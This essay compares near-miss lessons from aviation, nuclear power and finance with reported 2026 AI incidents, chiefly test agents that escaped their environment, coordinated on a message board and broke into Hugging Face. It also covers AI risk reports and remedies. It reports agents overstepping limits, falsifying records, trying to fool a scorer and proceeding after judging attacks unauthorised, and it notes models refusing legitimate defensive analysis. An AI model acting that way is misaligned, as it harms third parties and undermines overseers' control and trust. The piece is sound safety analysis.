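Homendy explained that controllers expected visual separation to work because it "repeatedly worked as expected". This expectation made a failure harder to notice when they were busy. Helicopter crews had a similar habit, and an Army instructor admitted that he sometimes told controllers he could see an aircraft before he had found it, if he knew it was far away. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of drift the "normalization of deviance" after studying the Challenger disaster. When a small departure from the rules causes no harm, people accept it and may go a little further next time.

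Each safe encounter is some evidence that the procedure works, so controllers had some reason to feel reassured. But a large number of safe encounters is weaker evidence of a low yearly risk than it seems. If *n* encounters pass without a collision, the chance of a collision in each could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For the 85 closest encounters, that is about 3.5%. There were about 26 of these a year, so the record was consistent with a rate as high as almost one collision a year.

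With ten times as many safe encounters in the same period, the limit for each one would fall to 0.35%, but there would be 260 a year, so the yearly limit would not change. The yearly limit depends only on the length of the record. Even thirty years without a collision would not rule out a rate of one every ten years, however many aircraft had passed each other safely.

The distances between aircraft are more informative than the lack of collisions. Radar recorded 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet on the two helicopter routes and 348 within 500 feet, so halving the distance cut the number by a factor of about twelve. If aircraft had passed each other at random, the factor would have been about four. This is reassuring, because it suggests that pilots, controllers and the layout of the routes did keep most aircraft apart. But if the number kept falling by the same factor each time the distance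 halved, two aircraft would pass within about 60 feet, close enough for these aircraft to touch, roughly once every 25 years. This estimate is crude, but the FAA had the data to make a better one before the accident.

The earlier study of American airlines found that they learned mainly from near-misses with obvious signs of danger. Most encounters over the Potomac looked like normal traffic to the people involved. The 2013 near-miss was the exception, but the controllers who took it as a warning had no power to move the route. The Washington figures stand out in hindsight, since people examined them so closely only because of the collision. But anyone at the FAA could have calculated the 75-foot gap from the charts, without any reports of close calls.

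## 2026: AI incidents read both as warnings and as reassurance

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The known damage was limited. Some people saw the incident as a warning that AI companies cannot control their own systems, while others saw it as careless engineering, as an advertisement, or as a success for Hugging Face's defenders. As at Reagan National airport, people inside the organisation had noticed signs of the danger before anyone outside was harmed. In September, CNN revealed a second near-miss, in which the US military had almost boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report.

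### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks that measure how well AI agents can exploit flaws in software. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the most the models could do. Most of the agents involved in the incident used a research model that the company never meant to release. Others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which became widely available on 9 July.

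Some agents reached the internet anyway, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026. The entry for 17 July comes from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date | What happened |
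|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After agents caused an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an investigation and fixed some weaknesses. Testing then resumed |
| 8 July | Agents in the new tests set up another message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, which it had detected earlier that week |
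| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intrusion had affected its own data |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI led staff to the agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility |

Hugging Face found the intrusion at least three days before OpenAI did. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face also went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. In the meantime, agents had turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a group of research computers there.

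Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal data and several login credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models and data on its site, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. OpenAI's more detailed August account said that agents had run programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken complete control of one and copied some private test data to a public page. OpenAI (2026) had also disclosed in late July that the agents used four accounts on four other services.

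### The case for a warning shot

*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, the day after OpenAI's admission. Hobbhahn pointed out that the attack had caused real harm even though nobody had intended it or taken part in it. He expected more powerful agents soon, and thought the incident was clear evidence that society did not know how to build them safely. Kahn and Forlini also recalled that some experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI".

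*Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, presents the attack as an extreme case of common behaviour. The British government's AI Security Institute had reported that month that every leading model it tested had cheated or tried to. The think tank also suspects that the public hears about few such incidents. It cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who explained that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than ones that stay within their own systems.

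Several people added that the world had been lucky. Booth wrote that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse, and Hobbhahn thought it fortunate that the victim was another AI company. But the choice of victim was not pure luck, because the agents went to Hugging Face for material it seemed to hold about their test, and a hospital would have had none. They also used accounts on unrelated services as stepping stones and for storage, however, so organisations with no connection to the test were not fully protected.

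### The case for a careless test

The computer scientist Cal Newport argued that nothing fundamentally surprising had happened. OpenAI had asked its models to break into things, and ExploitGym's designers had already found that agents often ignore the suggested approach. He blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness" and cited a Financial Times report that the company had used increasingly aggressive training methods to catch up with Anthropic, despite a warning that the methods could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident".

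Oli Buckley, a professor of cyber security at Loughborough University, also rejected the idea of a machine uprising. In *An AI system 'escaped' during a test and hacked a company*, he wrote that the models had not developed an agenda of their own, but that people had given them an objective and rewarded successful break-ins, and the models pursued that objective further than anyone anticipated. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face*, he said the failure lay in the test that people had designed.

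This reading is reassuring about AI but not about OpenAI. Newport told readers outside cyber security that they had little to worry about personally. But Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice could have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility.

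Part of the disagreement was about the word "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the security researcher Alan Woodward says the agent had simply done what people asked, by cheating. Hobbhahn replies that attacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do it, and that "rogue" can describe such behaviour without implying malice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) also calls the incident an early case of AI going rogue, but notes that the models kept running on OpenAI's own computers. So OpenAI could still turn them off once it noticed.

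Newport and Hobbhahn could both be right about the cause. If a company in a hurry forgot its precautions once, others may do the same, and the consequences will be worse with more capable models. Carelessness makes the incident easier to explain, but that explanation is reassuring only if there is reason to expect more care next time.

### An advertisement

OpenAI's first statement called the incident unprecedented and stressed that it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, said this made a convenient advertisement for the unreleased model.

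Klonick (2026), a law professor, developed this argument in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*. She thought OpenAI had described its own negligence as a feat of its technology shortly before it was due to sell shares to the public, though she did not think it had staged the attack. The company had even offered Hugging Face special access to its security models. She worried that lawmakers who believed this account would demand an off switch for overpowering machines. She preferred mandatory incident reports, outside audits of test environments, and liability for harm to third parties.

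Some people suspected a stunt, as Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column by a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, called that suspicion ridiculous. It argued that OpenAI had lost control of its models, attacked a partner and failed to notice for days, and that the police were involved. The columnist doubted that it was worth looking unable to control one's own product in order to look powerful.

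The evidence fits Klonick's version much better than the stunt theory. OpenAI's July statement credited its own security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the signs that staff had seen in May. The company may not have connected those signs by then, but the omission made the incident look more like a triumph of the models and less like a failure of supervision.

### A success for the defenders

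Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it "quite mind-blowing" that the agents had done all this by themselves. He also drew a lesson about who should have access to powerful AI.

Hugging Face spotted the intrusion using the AI that sorts through its security alarms. It then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the intruder had done. The leading commercial models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), and the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Delangue told Kahn and Forlini that open models let defenders do such work "without asking anyone's permission".

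His argument has a limit, because attackers can download the same models. Platformer pointed out that a company can suspend a hacker's account on a closed model but cannot take back an open one. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models with advanced hacking abilities. He argued that governments would then owe companies some protection, since "disarming people creates an obligation to defend them".

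Hugging Face's defence was also only a partial success. The company detected the intruding agents, removed them and rebuilt the affected machines, but only after they had spread through several parts of its network over a weekend. It later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests alerts had been slower before.

The attack may also have been slowing down by itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated it with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. The investigators did not know why so many stopped at once. If the runs had continued, Hugging Face's defenders would have had a harder job.

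### What the August reports changed

The reports that OpenAI and METR published on 26 August showed that the attack was a much larger collective effort than people had realised. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* says the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

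In July, OpenAI had said that its models were trying to steal the answers to the test, but METR found a different motive. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board, METR found, but had inferred that an automated scorer would check whether they had found those answers legitimately. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

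OpenAI traced much of this persistence to tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, but these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

These findings weaken the claim that the agents simply did what people asked. Some wrote in their reasoning that an attack on an outside company was probably unauthorised, then continued. One paused over this until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others refused to take part. This supports Hobbhahn's use of "rogue", although Buckley was still right that the record can be explained without malice.

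The reports also strengthened the case against OpenAI's management. Staff had seen the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about it or understand what it meant. Babcock & Wilcox had failed in a similar way before Three Mile Island, when engineers raised a problem with the emergency pumps and nobody followed it through. A month after these reports, the New York Times reported that two employees had emailed executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the newspaper, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of the article.

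The most reassuring finding concerned safeguards that OpenAI already had but was not using in these tests. It normally has other AI systems read a model's written reasoning and raise an alarm. OpenAI estimated that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In a separate experiment, giving the model the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT cut its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

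If that factor had applied in July, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. With so few, the message board might never have grown large enough to matter. But the estimate for the alarm is probably too optimistic, since OpenAI had used lessons from this incident to improve its monitoring. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it examined, which is worrying for any safeguard that relies on such records. And an alarm is useful only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI had failed to act on one in May.

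METR's investigation was also limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long records. They looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the earlier signs, the later intrusion into OpenAI's network or the company's remedies. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR wrote that nothing important had been removed, apart from exceptions it noted. METR acknowledged that it had tried not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The report was also copied to the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, where a commenter wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the NTSB.

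### Bills, letters and new rules

On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's admission, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives presented the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. The incident seems to have brought the bill publicity rather than inspired it, because its Republican sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, had introduced a separate bill on incident reporting on 25 June, before the break-in.

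The federal government had also become more willing to intervene before July. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that it alarmed national security officials. In June, President Trump invited companies to give the government early access to new models, and his administration used export controls to keep two of Anthropic's models off the market for two weeks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face incident might not lead to regulation by itself, but that regulators had now had several such shocks.

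On 3 August, leaders of a House subcommittee on cyber security asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day, 15 Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* asks why this incident got such a response when similar ones had not. Anthropic had reported in April that Mythos had escaped from a test environment, but the news was deep in a 244-page document. The essay suggests that people paid attention in July partly because OpenAI itself told them the incident mattered. That fits Birkland's point that an event can change policy only if people outside the industry hear about it.

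Other companies then looked for similar cases. Anthropic reviewed its records and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems, and Meta disclosed one on 6 August. These disclosures do not show that such incidents were becoming more common, because the companies had only just started looking.

Meanwhile, more than 40 companies and other organisations joined an alliance, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, to develop open security tools. Platformer described it as mostly a lobbying effort, at a time when the industry feared limits on open models.

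OpenAI's response changed over the summer. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported on 28 July that Altman was in Washington to press for the quick release of the company's latest model. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that the company's president declined to answer questions while its investigation continued.

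By late August, OpenAI had paused some of its training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now required automated monitoring whenever it trained or tested its most capable models with software tools. After the most severe alerts, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI attributed its new precautions to both the incident and the abilities of its coming Astra models, so it might have adopted some of these precautions even without the incident.

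### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report circulated in its ranks that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and analysts had used AI to produce it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed this for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

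The story rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). That article and Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) both attribute it to CNN, so they do not confirm it independently. AI's share of the blame is unclear because The Straits Times describes an analyst who misidentified the cargo. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* makes the most dramatic claim, that the report "almost started a war". A war would have required the boarding to go ahead and China to respond with force.

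Mehta (2026) recounts in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that officials discovered the mistake shortly before the operation. A defender of the military could say that people had checked the AI's work in time. A critic could reply that the report should never have reached an operational plan. The better reading depends on whether the mistake was caught by a required check, which should catch other mistakes too, or by one person who happened to have doubts, in which case the military was relying on luck.

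Few people could have this argument before September, because the incident was secret. Sagan had to search formerly classified archives to find Cold War false alarms. The armed forces may have had other close calls with AI that nobody has leaked.

### Which reading leads with whom

Hardly anyone defended OpenAI by saying that its safeguards had worked in July. By August the company itself was calling the incident a "warning shot", though it had at first presented it mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company later came to see the models' misaligned behaviour as the cause. As Klonick argued, a warning about the power of AI also makes the company that built it look impressive. But OpenAI's new precautions delayed its research, which makes its alarm more credible than a statement alone would.

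Lawmakers in both parties who have spoken about the incident have also read it more often as a warning than as reassurance. They disagree more about what to do than about whether to worry, and their proposals include off switches, outside testing and mandatory incident reports.

Independent specialists are more divided. Those who study AI safety mostly see a warning about the models, while many security engineers see a warning about the people who test them. Both groups found new evidence for their views in the August reports, which therefore did not settle the matter. Companies that make or depend on open models see Hugging Face's defence as a reason to keep such models available.

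The public was worried, but it is hard to say how much the incident contributed. In late September, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. This partisan gap is much less visible among politicians.

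However, the share of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, little changed since March. Opinions about the safety of nuclear plants had been similarly stable after Three Mile Island. Even after a summer of headlines about rogue AI, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, as Newport and Buckley did, while only 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. But 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards.

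## How far the older cases can guide the reading of AI incidents

Well before July 2026, people debating AI were using the older accidents to predict how the world would react to a serious incident. Some campaigners openly hoped for a "Three Mile Island for AI", alarming enough to make governments act but mild enough to survive. Others feared one because they believed the 1979 accident had turned Americans against a technology that would have saved lives. Both groups assumed that one accident can redirect an industry. Three Mile Island did transform safety rules and training, but reactor orders had begun to collapse before the accident.

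In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took a more technical lesson from the Flash Crash. An instruction to sell in proportion to trading volume was sensible, but it did damage once volume stopped being a good sign of how many people wanted to buy. The exchange's automatic five-second pause helped end the crash because it took effect faster than any person could have reacted. Bostrom concluded that some safeguards must be in place beforehand and work without waiting for human approval.

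The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, since OpenAI's staff did not notice the agents' activity until about a week after it began. But CME could define a dangerous moment with a single number, how far stop orders were about to move the price, and nobody has such a simple measure for an AI agent exceeding its instructions. The trading programs of 2010 were also not trying to get around the pause, whereas some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own records.

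### The argument from precedent

The hopeful argument about warning shots has four steps:

1. An AI incident does some harm, or nearly does, and people outside the industry notice.
2. They blame the technology or the way companies develop it, rather than one careless team.
3. They demand restraint.
4. Governments have a workable remedy ready and adopt it in time.

The first step is less reliable than it sounds, because public attention does not closely follow harm. In 1961 an accident at an Army reactor in Idaho killed three men, and far fewer people remember it than Three Mile Island, which killed nobody. Digital Spirits lists several AI incidents that might have served as warnings before July. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several successful intrusions. Congress responded with a hearing that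 also covered quantum and cloud computing. Over the next three months, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. The Mexican attacks did far more known harm than the break-in at Hugging Face but got much less attention.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book, predicts that people will get used to AI systems that try to escape, so each slightly more competent attempt will seem like old news. The stronger reaction in July is some evidence against this, since hardly anyone cared when Anthropic disclosed a similar escape in April.

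The second step depends on who explains the incident first. According to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than of misaligned goals, and later retreated from this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the letter better. Charles Perrow would have recognised the misconfiguration explanation as one that lets a company correct a setting and carry on. It was also partly true, because the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, and the test had connected them to the real internet by mistake.

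Yudkowsky and Soares concentrate on the third step. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might reply that bad people were the danger all along, and that the companies must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies might say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick. Bostrom described a similar scenario in 2014, in which driverless vehicles and military drones cause accidents, smarter systems cause fewer, and people wrongly conclude that smarter AI is always safer.

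Nuclear power offers little guidance on this step. After Three Mile Island, nobody proposed building more reactors to protect against reactor accidents. But AI is useful for defending against hackers who use AI, and Hugging Face relied on it in July. In response to the incident, the chief executives of Hugging Face and OpenAI argued for wider or faster access to powerful models, though OpenAI also paused some of its training.

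### What earlier shocks led to

The fourth step has the most supporting evidence. Researchers interested in international rules for AI have compared how governments responded to several earlier shocks.

| Event | International result | Conditions at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Voluntary safety reviews from 1982, but no treaty | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) existed, but the harm stayed in one country |
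| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A UN framework existed, and substitutes for the harmful chemicals were on the way |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two treaties within five months, on warning other countries and helping them | The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, and fallout had spread across Europe |
| Fukushima, 2011 | A non-binding action plan | The same agency existed |
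| Covid-19 | An agreement in 2025, without American participation or direct powers of enforcement | The World Health Organization existed, but governments disagreed about the virus's origin and competed for vaccines |

Treaties came most easily when a trusted institution and a remedy already existed, the cause was clear, and the harm crossed borders. But Three Mile Island is the only near-miss in the table, and it produced no treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is more encouraging. Within a year, the American and Soviet governments had set up a hotline and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests. The crisis had frightened both of them, while other governments could treat Three Mile Island as an American problem.

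Five or six famous cases cannot show how often a shock leads to an agreement. They also share the selection bias of the disasters of 1998 to 2011, since people remember the shocks that changed something. The different results of Chernobyl and Fukushima show that having the right institution is not enough.

People who have already prepared a plan can also use a largely unrelated incident to justify it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some American officials wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq before the attacks of September 2001, and used the attacks to justify it although Iraq was largely unconnected with them. Covid-19, by contrast, did not lead governments to ban the riskiest experiments on viruses, even though it may have started with a laboratory leak. Both cases fit Thomas Birkland's finding that an organised group with a remedy matters more than attention alone in changing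 policy.

Yudkowsky and Soares want remedies prepared now, and their argument is a good one for doing so. It is weak as a forecast because they allow that the world may ignore a warning shot, react disastrously or ban superintelligence. Almost any reaction would be consistent with what they wrote.

They also doubt that AI companies could learn from an accident even if the companies wanted to. They think developers mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning what caused it. NASA's engineers, by contrast, traced the 1967 fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts to probable causes such as damaged wiring and pure oxygen in the cabin, and redesigned the spacecraft. The investigations of August 2026 partly answer the doubt about AI companies. METR reconstructed what OpenAI's agents were trying to do from their written reasoning, and OpenAI traced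 much of the agents' persistence to tasks that may have been impossible. These findings are enough to improve the next test, but they don't explain why some agents attacked another company and others refused.

### Evidence that goes out of date

A nuclear plant may run for forty years with much the same equipment, so its operating record builds up over time. AI companies replace their models within months, and a safeguard that worked on one model may not work on the next.

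The method that Barrett and colleagues used for false missile alarms can show how much replacing models weakens a safety record. If a safeguard has held in *n* incidents, its estimated chance of failing next time is 1/(*n* + 2). After 100 harmless incidents, that is about 1%. Now suppose that each model is involved in ten harmless incidents before a new one replaces it, and that evidence from earlier models counts for half as much after each replacement. By the end of any model's life, the record is worth at most 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 incidents, so the estimate cannot fall below 1/22, or about 4.5%. Each time a new model arrives, the record drops to at most 10 incidents and the estimate rises to at least 1/12, or about 8%, however many years have passed without a disaster.

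The halving is invented, and the right figure depends on the safeguard. Cutting off a computer's network connection should work about as well on a new model as on an old one. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may work less well on the next model, which might reason differently or detect the monitor.

Warnings also go out of date. OpenAI could say that most of the agents in July used a research model it never meant to release. John Downer called this argument the relevance defence when nuclear companies said that other plants were different. The argument is better for AI than for reactors because the models do change. But a company that uses it to dismiss a warning cannot also rely on the good behaviour of its old models.

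Evidence may now be going out of date faster. Most of the evaluators in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, as Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

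### Why nothing worse has happened

A period without a catastrophe, like a single near-miss, is reassuring only if the safeguards prevented the harm. In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) "low" as of July. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

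Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and to its efforts to train models to behave well. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

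The reason a near-miss did not become a catastrophe matters because AI capabilities are growing. Imagine two companies whose models each have a 10% chance of attempting something catastrophic. At the first, the model has a 1% chance of being able to do it, and the safeguards would miss half of competent attempts. At the second, the model has a 50% chance of being able to do it, but the safeguards would miss only 1%. Both companies face a risk of 1 in 2,000. If both then build models that are certainly able to do it, the first company's risk rises to 1 in 20 and the second's to only 1 in 1,000.

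Davis-Besse is the closest parallel among the older cases. The operators made a mistake there, but it did no damage, largely because the reactor was running at low power. Anyone who had taken the event as proof that operators could handle a stuck valve would have mistaken the effect of low power for the operators' skill.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". The first limitation it states is that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. Anthropic later assesses how likely it is to prevent harm if a model is misaligned, and claims only that prevention is "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is both widespread and unknown to the company.

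A safeguard can also stay broken through months without harm. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the company missed an eleven-month gap in one of the filters against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Until the gap was found, those months would have looked like evidence that the filter worked.

A warning sign can also appear when the risk is low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

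### Who holds the record, and what counts

The FAA had the radar tracks of aircraft over the Potomac, and American regulators could eventually reconstruct almost every trade in the Flash Crash. By contrast, most evidence about AI incidents belongs to the company whose conduct is in question.

Anthropic let METR see far more for its November assessment than for the October review, which relied only on the company's internal report. But it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. The nuclear industry also kept its inspectors' reports secret, but plant owners were less worried about helping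 competitors, because they all stood to lose if one of them had an accident.

Developers have one advantage over the older industries because they keep very complete records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found its three break-ins by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic discovered a fourth break-in, from January, while gathering material for METR in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An airline could not review every flight so thoroughly. But outsiders know about the missed break-in only because Anthropic told them.

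The British government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 attempts, the model did things outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

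Anthropic's first search therefore found about one incident per 47,000 transcripts, while the British test had one in every five attempts. The first rate is far more reassuring, but the two differ by a factor of about 10,000 partly because the models and tasks were different, and partly because Anthropic's total included every transcript in which it thought the model could have reached the internet. There is no agreed standard for what to count as an incident or what to divide the count by. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can compare precursors between plants because its staff apply one severity threshold to all of them.

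### What the borrowed remedies could settle

Compulsory reports could settle whether an incident happened and when the company knew. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. Such deadlines would make it harder for a company to leave early signs out of its account, as OpenAI did in July.

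But California's definition suits accidents better than near-misses. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can also count, but only outside tests designed to provoke this, and only if it shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. OpenAI could argue that the attack on Hugging Face met neither condition. A useful count of precursors would require a lower threshold, which would also bring in many trivial reports. The bills in Congress could create one national standard, though a weak one might leave outsiders with less information than they have now. According to Mowshowitz, a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law.

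A confidential reporting scheme like NASA's would help staff learn whether people elsewhere had seen the same thing. An engineer who noticed agents building a message board in May could have described it to other laboratories without anyone deciding whether it was dangerous. The reports could not show how common such behaviour was, because they would depend on people's willingness to file them. AI engineers would also need different protections from pilots. Immunity from FAA penalties was a strong incentive for pilots because they mainly feared the FAA, whereas an AI engineer is more likely to fear an employer or a lawsuit over trade secrets. A confidential scheme is little help if managers have already heard the warning, as at OpenAI, where two employees had emailed executives about weak monitoring.

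Outside investigators could do the most to settle why an incident was not worse. They could find out why so many of OpenAI's agents stopped on 12 July, or whether a required check stopped the US military from boarding the Chinese ship, but they need a legal right to the evidence. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) recounts that major findings in the OpenAI case emerged only after the company supplied more complete data. The investigators had also read the transcripts using copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the agents in the attack had used. The copies repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and were too confident.

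A public body can also lack independence. The AI Security Institute reported its incident with Mythos 5, but it had also designed the test and left internet access on. The NTSB avoids this problem because it does not run airports or certify aircraft. But that separation also means it can only make recommendations, and the FAA did not adopt the ones that might have prevented the Turkish DC-10 crash.

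Regular inspections deal better with evidence that goes out of date. METR argues in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for judging misalignment than assessments of a single model at its public release. Employees may use a model for months before the public sees it, or use one the company never releases. The nuclear industry's inspectors visited each site about every two years, which would be far too infrequent for AI.

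Inspectors could assess how strong a company's safeguards are today, and a government agency could read the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public and keep it from competitors. But neither could say how capable the next model will be or decide how much risk is acceptable. The Kemeny Commission also left the question of acceptable risk to others after a six-month investigation.
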